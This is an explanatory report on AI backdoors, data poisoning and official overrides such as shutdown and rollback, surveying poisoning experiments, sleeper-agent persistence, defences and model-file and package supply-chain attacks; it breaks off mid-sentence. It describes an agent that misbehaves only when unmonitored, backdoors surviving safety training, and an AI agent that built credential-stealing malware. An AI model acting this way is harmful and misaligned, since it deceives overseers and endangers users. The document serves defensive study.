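# Backdoors in AI Systems and Official Power to Shut Down, Reset or Override a Deployed Model

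## What is a backdoor in an AI system, and how does it differ from an override?

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a hidden feature that changes the system's behaviour, or gives access to it, under conditions known to whoever planted it. An override is a declared power to stop, restrict, roll back or change a deployed model against the wishes of its user or operator. The two can work in very similar ways, since each lets someone other than the user decide what the system does. They differ mostly in who knows about the mechanism, who may use it and who can check how it was used. All three depend on where the mechanism sits in the system.

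### The terms

The word "backdoor" comes from ordinary computer security, where its meaning is not settled. The *backdoor* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) public glossary describes "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system". The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which collects official US definitions, includes one that describes a hidden and typically unauthorised mechanism and another, from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's 2020 report, that covers any intentionally designed vulnerability that enables access. An access route that a supplier announces publicly would be a backdoor under the commission's definition but not under NIST's. So whether a government-ordered shutdown switch counts as a backdoor depends partly on which definition the speaker is using.

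Work on AI generally treats concealment as essential. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's reference vocabulary for attacks on learning systems, use "trojan" for a malicious, hard-to-detect change to a model that alters its function when the attacker gives a signal, called the trigger. In their example from image recognition, the trigger is a small square of white pixels, and the model gives any picture containing it the label the attacker chose. They add that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the backdoor would spoil the model's everyday performance and make its users suspicious.

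A trigger can also be a circumstance. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes a proof of concept in which an AI agent first works out whether a human is monitoring it and misbehaves only if it concludes that nobody is.

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. It is one way to create a backdoor, but an attacker may also poison data to make a model perform worse.

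Declared powers over a deployed model include shutdown, which stops it from producing output for some or all users, and rollback, which replaces the model or its settings with an earlier version. OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outside evaluation found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show what a developer can do while it still controls the model. The "kill switch" in current policy debate is an emergency form of override. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the safety systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous.

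All of these powers require privileged access, which is permission that ordinary users do not have to change or stop a system. NIST's *privileged user* entry describes someone with this access as "authorized (and therefore, trusted)". That inference is questionable because a computer can check whether an account has authorisation, but not whether the person using it deserves trust.

### From training data to the user

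Suppose a hospital group buys an assistant that drafts discharge letters. The supplier made it by adapting a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company had trained. This arrangement is common. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often handle the data, the training, the deployment and the final application.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers and data workers assemble a model's training data by collecting an immense number of examples from across the internet, then cleaning and filtering them. The developer decides what stays in, but strangers wrote most of the material, so anyone who can get text onto a page the developer later collects has some small influence over the model.

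The next stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs the data through the model and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The staff who run the training code have power over the model at this stage, as does, to some degree, the company that owns the computers if the developer rents them. Insiders can tamper with training without having to break in. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, but they caution that information on the incident is limited.

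In post-training, the developer turns this "base model" into an assistant by training it on chosen examples and rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The hospital's assistant goes through this twice, first at the foundation model's developer and then at the supplier, which adds medical letters to the training data. Whoever writes the examples or supplies the ratings influences how the model behaves.

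Training produces a weights file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and anyone who can write to the file can alter the model without touching any training data. Reese and colleagues list this route separately from data poisoning.

The weights produce answers only when serving code loads and runs them. The company running the service usually adds filters, web access and other tools around that code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system built around several models. The organisation that controls the serving code can block an account, add a filter or swap one weights file for another without any retraining.

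The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, comes last before the user. The supplier might use it to tell the assistant to write in plain English and never to suggest a change of dose. Editing the prompt takes minutes, but it is a weak form of control because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems to this shared channel, since hostile text in a document can displace the operator's instructions. That attack, called prompt injection, needs no backdoor because the attacker plants nothing in the model beforehand.

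The doctor who uses the assistant controls only the request and any documents sent with it. The hospital may also control the system prompt, if the supplier allows it, but it cannot see anything earlier in the chain. Overrides such as shutdown and rollback mostly act late in the chain, on the serving code and the choice of weights file, whereas an attacker can train a backdoor into the model long before the customer has heard of the product.

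### Malicious code and learned behaviour

In February 2026 Microsoft published an account of backdoors in language models. It divides a model into weights and the code that turns them into output, either of which an attacker may tamper with.

Tampering with code is the older problem. An attacker hides a program in a model file, or in the descriptive data that comes with it, and the program runs on the host computer when someone loads the model. The program can do all its damage to the computer and its data before the model answers any questions. Malware scanners are the first line of defence because there is a program for them to find.

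A model with a learned backdoor has been trained to do what the attacker wants when a trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is stored in the same tables of numbers as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate program, and nobody can read it as a line of instructions. Security researchers call such models "sleeper agents". The AI company Anthropic built some as an experiment and found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour.

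Learned backdoors are also less exact than those in software. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work as well as the full one. This helps defenders who are searching for the trigger, and it means that the person who planted the backdoor cannot count on being the only one able to set it off.

Some cases fall outside the division. An attacker can alter the model's architecture, the mathematical design that determines how the weights combine. The flaw is then neither in a program that runs at loading nor in anything the model learned. The IARPA programme also found what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Because nobody planted it, it is a vulnerability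 rather than a backdoor under the definition given at the start, but a customer looking at the model's behaviour may be unable to tell which it is.

According to Reese and colleagues, people have found models carrying malicious code in public repositories, but as of January 2026 nobody had reported hidden triggers outside research settings. The programme's teams ran their detectors on models from such repositories and identified no coordinated attack. This is fairly reassuring about small models, but much less so about large language models, for which the same report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete.

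### Four questions that separate a backdoor from an override

Good intentions do not determine whether a mechanism is a backdoor or an override. BackdoorAlign, a defence that Reese and colleagues describe, uses a backdoor technique for a protective purpose. It trains a secret trigger into a model so that the operator can bring out safe answers without the user seeing the trigger. Four practical questions are a better way to classify such cases than motive.

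| Question | Backdoor | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Is it disclosed? | No; the people who rely on the system do not know it exists | Yes, although the passwords or keys stay secret |
| Who may use it? | In effect, anyone who knows or stumbles on the trigger | People named in a contract, a policy or a law |
| What can it do? | Whatever its planter built in, up to anything the system itself can do | What its terms allow: stop, restrict, roll back or change |
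| Is its use recorded? | At best as an ordinary request | It should be, in a log that someone else can read |

The difference between a backdoor and an override depends mostly on whether the access is disclosed, and to whom. In the hospital example, the supplier's engineers build a maintenance command into the serving code. When the command is sent with the right key, the assistant stops drafting letters and goes back to last month's version. The engineers have an honest reason, which is to act quickly if an update starts producing dangerous letters. TechTarget's *backdoor (computing)* notes that developers do create this kind of access for troubleshooting, and that attackers then use it.

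If the supplier never tells the hospital about the command, it is a backdoor from the hospital's point of view, however well the supplier has documented it internally. The hospital cannot ask who is able to use it, and if the assistant stops, staff cannot tell whether it failed or someone stopped it deliberately. The same command becomes an override, with no change to the code, if the supplier writes it into the contract, names the two engineers who may use it, and sends the hospital a record of each use.

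A thief who obtains one engineer's key can still use the override to stop the letters, and the system will treat the thief as an authorised engineer. Disclosure has given the hospital a chance to prepare a fallback and to insist on a second approver, but it has not made the override itself more secure, and more people now know there is an override to attack.

The scope of an override matters as much as its existence. A power to stop the assistant can deprive doctors of a tool, but a power to change it can put a wrong dose into a letter, which is much closer to what a malicious backdoor might do. Feldgoise and colleagues write that an intervention can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that a broader one may cause more disruption to people who had nothing to do with the incident.

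Reliable records are hard to guarantee. Guidance for US defence contractors, in the copy published as Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.7*, requires an audit log entry whenever someone performs a privileged function. But the Australian government's definition of *Privileged user accounts* includes accounts that can modify event logs. If the same account can use an override and edit the log, the record proves little, so the log has to be kept where the holder of the override cannot access it. A learned backdoor creates a different problem, because its trigger will look like any other request even in a complete and accurate log.

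### Three forms of deployment

How much of this a customer or a developer can control depends on where the model runs.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud provider controls, and users reach it over a network. The host can monitor use and refuse customers. It can also roll out a fix to everyone at once, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, though a bad change could spread the same way.

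But the host is not always the developer. According to AWS's *Data protection* page for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting other companies' models, Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that Amazon owns and operates. The providers cannot access those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. A developer that wanted to stop or replace its model there would therefore have to go through Amazon. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism the "intervention owner", and stress that this may not be the developer.

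Running a copy on the customer's own network shifts that control to the customer, who runs the machines and decides what connects to them. The supplier keeps only the powers that the contract and the software allow. Many organisations choose this arrangement for security, but Reese and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security by itself, since an intruder or an insider can also tamper with a private copy. Isolation also does not remove a backdoor that was already in the weights when the model arrived. A remote override needs a connection to the supplier, but a learned backdoor can be activated during ordinary use by any input that contains the trigger.

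An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so nobody holds an override over all the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update with its release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which it could not reverse. When they wrote, that model had more than 3 million monthly downloads from the repository Hugging Face. A repository can take a model down, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working, and no developer can make their owners install a correction. Users can also disable any external filter that came with the model.

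Open-weight models are also often modified and redistributed many times, and each time somebody could add a backdoor. But outsiders can examine the weights. Microsoft's scanner for learned backdoors needs the model files, so it cannot check a model that its owner offers only over a network. The customers of a hosted model, who benefit most from a quick shutdown or rollback, therefore have to rely on the host to look for backdoors.

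The three forms can overlap. For example, a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can switch off only its own copy.

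## How can training data put a backdoor into a model?

An attacker who can get text into a model's training data can teach the model to respond to a trigger, without access to the model, its code or the developer's computers. In the hospital example, the poisoned text could have entered with the web pages that the foundation model's developer collected. Researchers have planted backdoors this way in models they trained for the purpose. It is much less clear how well the method would work against the largest commercial models, which developers train on far more data and give much more post-training.

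### How a model learns a rare association

During pretraining, a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more likely. This is how a model learns that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France is". The same procedure works on any pattern in the data, including ones the developer doesn't want. If a few hundred documents contain an unusual sequence that is always followed by the same odd kind of text, the model can learn that connection too.

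The model keeps the connection between the trigger and the odd behaviour because the trigger is rare. Clean documents hardly ever contain it, so training on them does almost nothing to correct what the model has learned about it. Their huge number of normal examples does quickly correct any tendency to produce the odd behaviour everywhere, so the model learns to produce it only when the trigger appears.

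Experiments with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) support this account. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters (weights). Thirty-six runs produced a working backdoor with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. The clean data kept the backdoor hidden in 31 of those 36 models, which misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

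Ordinary tests miss such a backdoor because their questions rarely contain the trigger. If a trigger turns up by chance in one request in ten million, a test with 10,000 questions has about a 0.1% chance of containing it, and a tester who saw one strange answer might dismiss it as a glitch. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) backdoored models to produce gibberish. When the trigger was absent, they could not distinguish these models from clean models of the same size by the quality of the text. Asking more questions of the same kind helps very little, which is one reason some defenders scan the finished model instead.

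### How much poisoned data it takes

Until recently, researchers mostly measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of it. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, that is a billion tokens, a lot of text for anyone to plant. On this view, large models are relatively safe because their training sets are so big.

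Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption in the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw proportionally more clean data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting set-ups three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

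The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder for a language model to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text is visibly degraded at that point. At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

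The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (20 for each of its 13 billion parameters), so the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, they made up 0.0035%. The attack worked on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had processed in between.

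Souly and colleagues then planted a second backdoor, which made a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned samples predicted success much better than the share did. They tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text before it learns the behaviour. On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored model's scores differed from the original's by at most one percentage point. Just after poisoning, the model also reacted to some sequences that merely resembled the trigger, as did the models Microsoft examined. Further training on clean data soon removed most of these false activations, while the backdoor itself faded slowly. This makes the backdoor harder for defenders to find, because they would be more likely to come across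 a loose trigger by chance.

The count also dominated when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they fitted a curve to the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wants:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and n raised to that power approaches 1 for any realistic n, so the size of the dataset has little effect. On this curve, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. The exact formula is tentative, since Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions would fit the same data about as well.

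The nearly constant count differs between attacks and is not always 250. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the threshold for a fine-tuning backdoor was around 50 examples in models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, which concerns agents that make hidden calls to outside tools, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up nearly half of the data. The count also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the size of the step at each training update.

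The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one simple behaviour in one set of models. Gibberish is probably among the easiest things to teach a model, because the output doesn't have to make sense. Anthropic wrote in its account of the study that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training.

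### Whether later training removes the backdoor

A backdoor that enters through web text has to survive everything that the developer does after pretraining.

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive later training is an Anthropic experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could persist through training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to correct it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it look safer than it was.

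But Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* themselves, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that it is uncertain whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove an existing backdoor, but not that an outsider could insert one through the web.

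Zhang and colleagues studied that problem in October 2024. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of the data, and then gave the models clean post-training for helpfulness and safety. They tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from its instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model's answers for every user, so it was data poisoning but not a backdoor. All except the harmful-request attack had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack persisted through post-training even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

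The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted were less durable. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, its attack success rate slowly declined. They also simulated safety training by fine-tuning backdoored models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They therefore state that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack.

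Most of these results fit a rough pattern. Post-training tends to remove a backdoor when it trains directly against the unwanted behaviour, as safety training does for harmful requests and the simulated safety training did for answers in German. It tends not to remove behaviour that its examples don't cover, such as gibberish after a rare sequence. *Sleeper Agents* is the main exception. Souly and colleagues note that it involved larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning, which may be closer to how developers now work. The pattern is only a reasonable guess, because the experiments differ in many ways.

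### A backdoor that survived the training of an agent

The strongest evidence that poisoned web text could affect a finished product comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent take a harmful action on its user's computer, which is more serious than printing nonsense. They pretrained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to fine-tune the models on ordinary requests and computer commands, train them on preferred answers for safety, and apply reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

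The researchers tested two kinds of trigger: text that can occur naturally in a user's request, and a rare sequence that an attacker would first have to place where the agent will read it. They ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a success if at least one run produced the attacker's command. They argue that this is the appropriate measure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once.

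| Model size | Natural trigger, 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

At 4 billion parameters, the natural trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts within 32 tries, but on only about half of single tries. For the rare trigger, a uniform 1.8% chance per try would produce at least one success in 32 tries about 44% of the time. The observed figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts. Most prompts did not set off the backdoor in 32 tries, and those that did set it off on roughly one try in six. An attacker could not rely on the rare trigger in any particular case, but a company with many thousands of users would still have to take it seriously.

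These figures are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the natural trigger, results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, although only the random starting point had changed. How the researchers wrote the poisoned documents mattered even more. The table gives results for the better of two designs. With the other, the largest model reached only 3.2% for the natural trigger and almost zero for the rare one.

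The backdoor was hard to detect from the agents' ordinary performance. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models started with the right command in 67.2% of tests, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and got the whole command exactly right in 11.5%, compared with 11.9%. The finished agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger.

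Checking the model early would not have been much better. With the rare trigger, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model worked only 0.4% of the time after pretraining. That rate rose to 13.1% after clean fine-tuning taught the model to follow instructions and issue commands, skills it needed to act on the backdoor. Later training stages reduced the rate only modestly.

### Model size and the number of poisoned documents

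The two main studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size because they held different things constant. Souly and colleagues found that size made almost no difference, while Hu and colleagues found that success rose steeply with size.

Souly and colleagues gave every model the same number of poisoned documents but gave the larger models more clean text. The extra clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models generally learn more from each example, so the two effects could have offset each other. Hu and colleagues trained all three models in their main experiment on 100 billion tokens, so the amount of poison and its share of the data were the same for each. Without extra dilution, any advantage that larger models have in learning or keeping a rare association would show up directly. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at keeping such an association through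 post-training.

The studies also measured different things. In the first study, every model thoroughly learned to produce gibberish, so model size could make little difference, and the researchers measured this behavior before any post-training. The action in the second study was harder to learn and had to last through three more stages of training.

The two studies also used very different amounts of poison. A share of 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in the first study. Hu and colleagues also made five runs with only 250 poisoned documents, across all three model sizes, and the finished agent never produced the attacker's command. These runs suggest that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor, but they don't refute the earlier finding. Their documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so the runs contained roughly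 an eighth as much poisoned text as the first study, and none was repeated.

Further runs make the effect of model size look less certain than the table does. In these runs, Hu and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents at 50,000 and gave larger models more clean text, as in the first study. With the rare trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, so the middle model's higher rate may be mostly chance. Still, the success rate grew steadily with size only in the experiments where every model had the same training data.

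Other studies found differing effects of model size. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than one with 1.5 billion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used poisoned data to make models favour one company over another, without any trigger. Clean fine-tuning removed more of this bias from larger models. About 40% of it remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of fine-tuning attacks and found no steady relationship with model size. The safest conclusion is that a developer cannot count on a larger model or a larger dataset for protection.

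### Has anyone confirmed such an attack on a frontier model?

None of these experiments confirms that poisoned data put a backdoor into a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in Hu and colleagues' study had 4 billion, while frontier models are far bigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the 250-document result does not by itself prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

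The closest case is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that was no longer a leading one by 2025. Souly and colleagues backdoored it through OpenAI's service for customers to fine-tune the model on their own data. They poisoned only their own fine-tuned version and did not show that an outsider could have poisoned the model that everyone else used.

Reese and colleagues noted that no attack outside the laboratory had been reported by January 2026. That is some evidence that none had happened, but it is weaker than it seems, because developers' routine tests would probably miss a good backdoor, and a developer that found one might prefer to fix it quietly.

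Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in commercial-scale models. They are extrapolating from three fairly small model sizes, and they acknowledge that confirming it would take far more computing power than they had. They also mention that many developers now add a stage of training on selected high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how that affects a backdoor.

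Zhang and colleagues suggested that a developer could deliberately include harmless backdoors in a large training run, at several levels of poisoning, and check which ones survive to the end. Only companies that train frontier models can do this, and the results would be much more informative than further experiments on small models. The developer would have to make sure that the backdoors were harmless and that its customers knew about them.

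### Defences in the training data

A developer can try to keep poisoned text out of the training data by choosing its sources, filtering the text it collects, or rewriting that text before training.

Choosing sources depends on provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from and who could have changed it. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Graf and colleagues add that developers could treat public comments separately from the main text of a page, be more suspicious of pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates for additions. Even respected websites can be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which many developers use and consider reliable. Strict rules on provenance also reduce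 the data available to a developer, because a great deal of useful writing on the internet is anonymous.

Filtering removes much of the poisoned text, but largely by accident. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an outsider adds to a web page would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planted comments on stored copies of pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of these comments, and 5.5% of those kept also passed the quality filters of one open training pipeline. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that a planted comment could reach the training set through about 0.13% of all pages.

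The pipeline discarded around 96% of the planted comments, but it also discarded 92.8% of genuine ones. Its filters targeted badly written or repetitive pages and had no specific way to recognise an attack. The estimate applies only to that pipeline, and a company's private filters may do better or worse.

Filtering is also harder because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, however much clean data is added. If 250 documents are enough for an attack and 100 are not, a filter has to remove 150 of 250 poisoned documents, or 60%. If there are 25,000, it has to remove 99.6%. A stricter filter also removes more harmless text. Zhang and colleagues warn that such filters can erase the experiences of marginalised groups, and that checking a pretraining dataset by hand is impossible.

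Anthropic is more optimistic, and describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model with methods the attacker may not have foreseen. Anthropic also thinks attackers are limited far more by the difficulty of getting any text into the dataset than by the number of documents they need. This is a fair argument, but the defender has an advantage only if the developer checks for poisoning and has a method that can detect it.

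Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer mixes them with similar clean examples. Checking one dataset at a time may therefore not be enough to catch a backdoor.

Rewriting fine-tuning data has given some of the better results against backdoors. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rephrase every training example before fine-tuning. With each one, they gave the model similar examples that were known to be harmless, to steer it towards safe wording. The rephrasing is meant to remove the trigger, the harmful response or the link between them. Across five backdoor attacks and four models of up to 8 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Without the harmless examples, it fell only to 40.2%.

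The other defences in the comparison mostly did worse. One that changes the fine-tuning process left the average at 68.6%. Another, which screens each token as the model writes its answer, lowered it to 49.0% and did slightly better than rewriting on one of the four models, but it made the whole process about seven times slower. Rewriting added 38.5% to the running time in the same test.

However, an attack that still works nearly a third of the time is a serious problem, and rewriting an entire pretraining corpus would be a much larger job than rewriting these small fine-tuning datasets. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting poisoned web text removed the signal from crude, unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in normal prose. This is expected, since a good rewrite is supposed to keep the meaning. The developer also has to trust the model that does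 the rewriting, which could have a backdoor of its own.

Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another, so a developer would be unwise to depend on any of these measures alone. Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict and monitor what an agent does, for example by isolating it from the rest of the computer and asking a person to confirm risky actions. In the hospital, having a doctor approve every letter would serve this purpose, provided the doctor has time to read them properly.

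## How can a backdoor get in through code, model files or an outside trainer?

An attacker who can't influence the training data can still tamper with the software around a model, the model file, or the training itself. In the hospital example, the supplier might download a foundation model from a public repository, load it using free software packages that strangers maintain, and pay another firm to fine-tune it. Somebody could add a backdoor at any of these steps.

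### Thompson's compiler

The underlying problem is much older than language models. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how he demonstrated it with a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into the instructions a computer runs. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of Unix's login program and mistranslated it. The resulting login program accepted both the correct password and another one that Thompson knew.

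Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into every new copy of itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source code. The source code of both programs then showed no sign of the backdoor, but each new compiler still contained both changes and inserted the backdoor into the login program.

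Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Checking the source code doesn't help if the tool that translates it has been tampered with. He added that he could have tampered with any program that handles other programs, and that the closer the program is to the hardware, the harder the tampering is to detect.

In a language model, the training data and training code correspond to the source code, and the weights correspond to the compiled program. A customer who inspects the data and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned little about weights that somebody else produced. Nobody can yet read all the weights of a large model, whereas experts can read compiled instructions with enough effort. Almost no customer can follow Thompson's advice to create everything themselves. Coffee's more practical advice, in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (2004),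 is to treat important systems as untrustworthy and set independent limits on what they can do.

### Model files that run code

Whether a model file can run a hidden program when it is loaded depends partly on its format. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel write that Python's pickle format and older files from PyTorch, a popular AI software library, allow this. They cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

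A model repository may also hold separate program files that the model supposedly needs. In November 2026 JFrog found a fake version of a small Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent built the fake model and exposed its own credentials by running it on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it. Five hours later the same account uploaded a "model" that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

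Loading software often blocks such program files from running unless the user allows it, but this safeguard can fail. Mascellino reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (July 2026) that three flaws in a Hugging Face library let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

A case from late November 2026 involved GGUF, a common format for sharing models that people run on their own computers. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker had attached a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely to the end of the model file. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates the uploads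 to 22 and 24 November and the scan to 26 November, so discovery took two to four days. Hugging Face disabled the models, but one copy was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing service, when Faisal wrote.

The attacker later altered the chat template, text in the file that determines how the software presents each prompt to the model, so that the model printed a command to unpack the hidden program. Loading the model did not start the program, so a person or an agent presumably had to run that command. The number of infected computers is therefore probably well below 2,428, despite the word "victims" in Düzgün's title. Even so, the attacker controlled what the model told its users without changing its weights.

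### Compromised software packages

An attacker can reach many more computers through the packages that AI developers install. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository where a project's maintainers upload new versions. Many users automatically install the latest version.

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used library for recognising objects in images, and added software that used the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. The library had almost 60 million downloads at the time, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first bad version appeared on 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours, and a second was up for an hour the next day. The attackers released two more on 7 December, the first of which stayed up for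 about eight hours.

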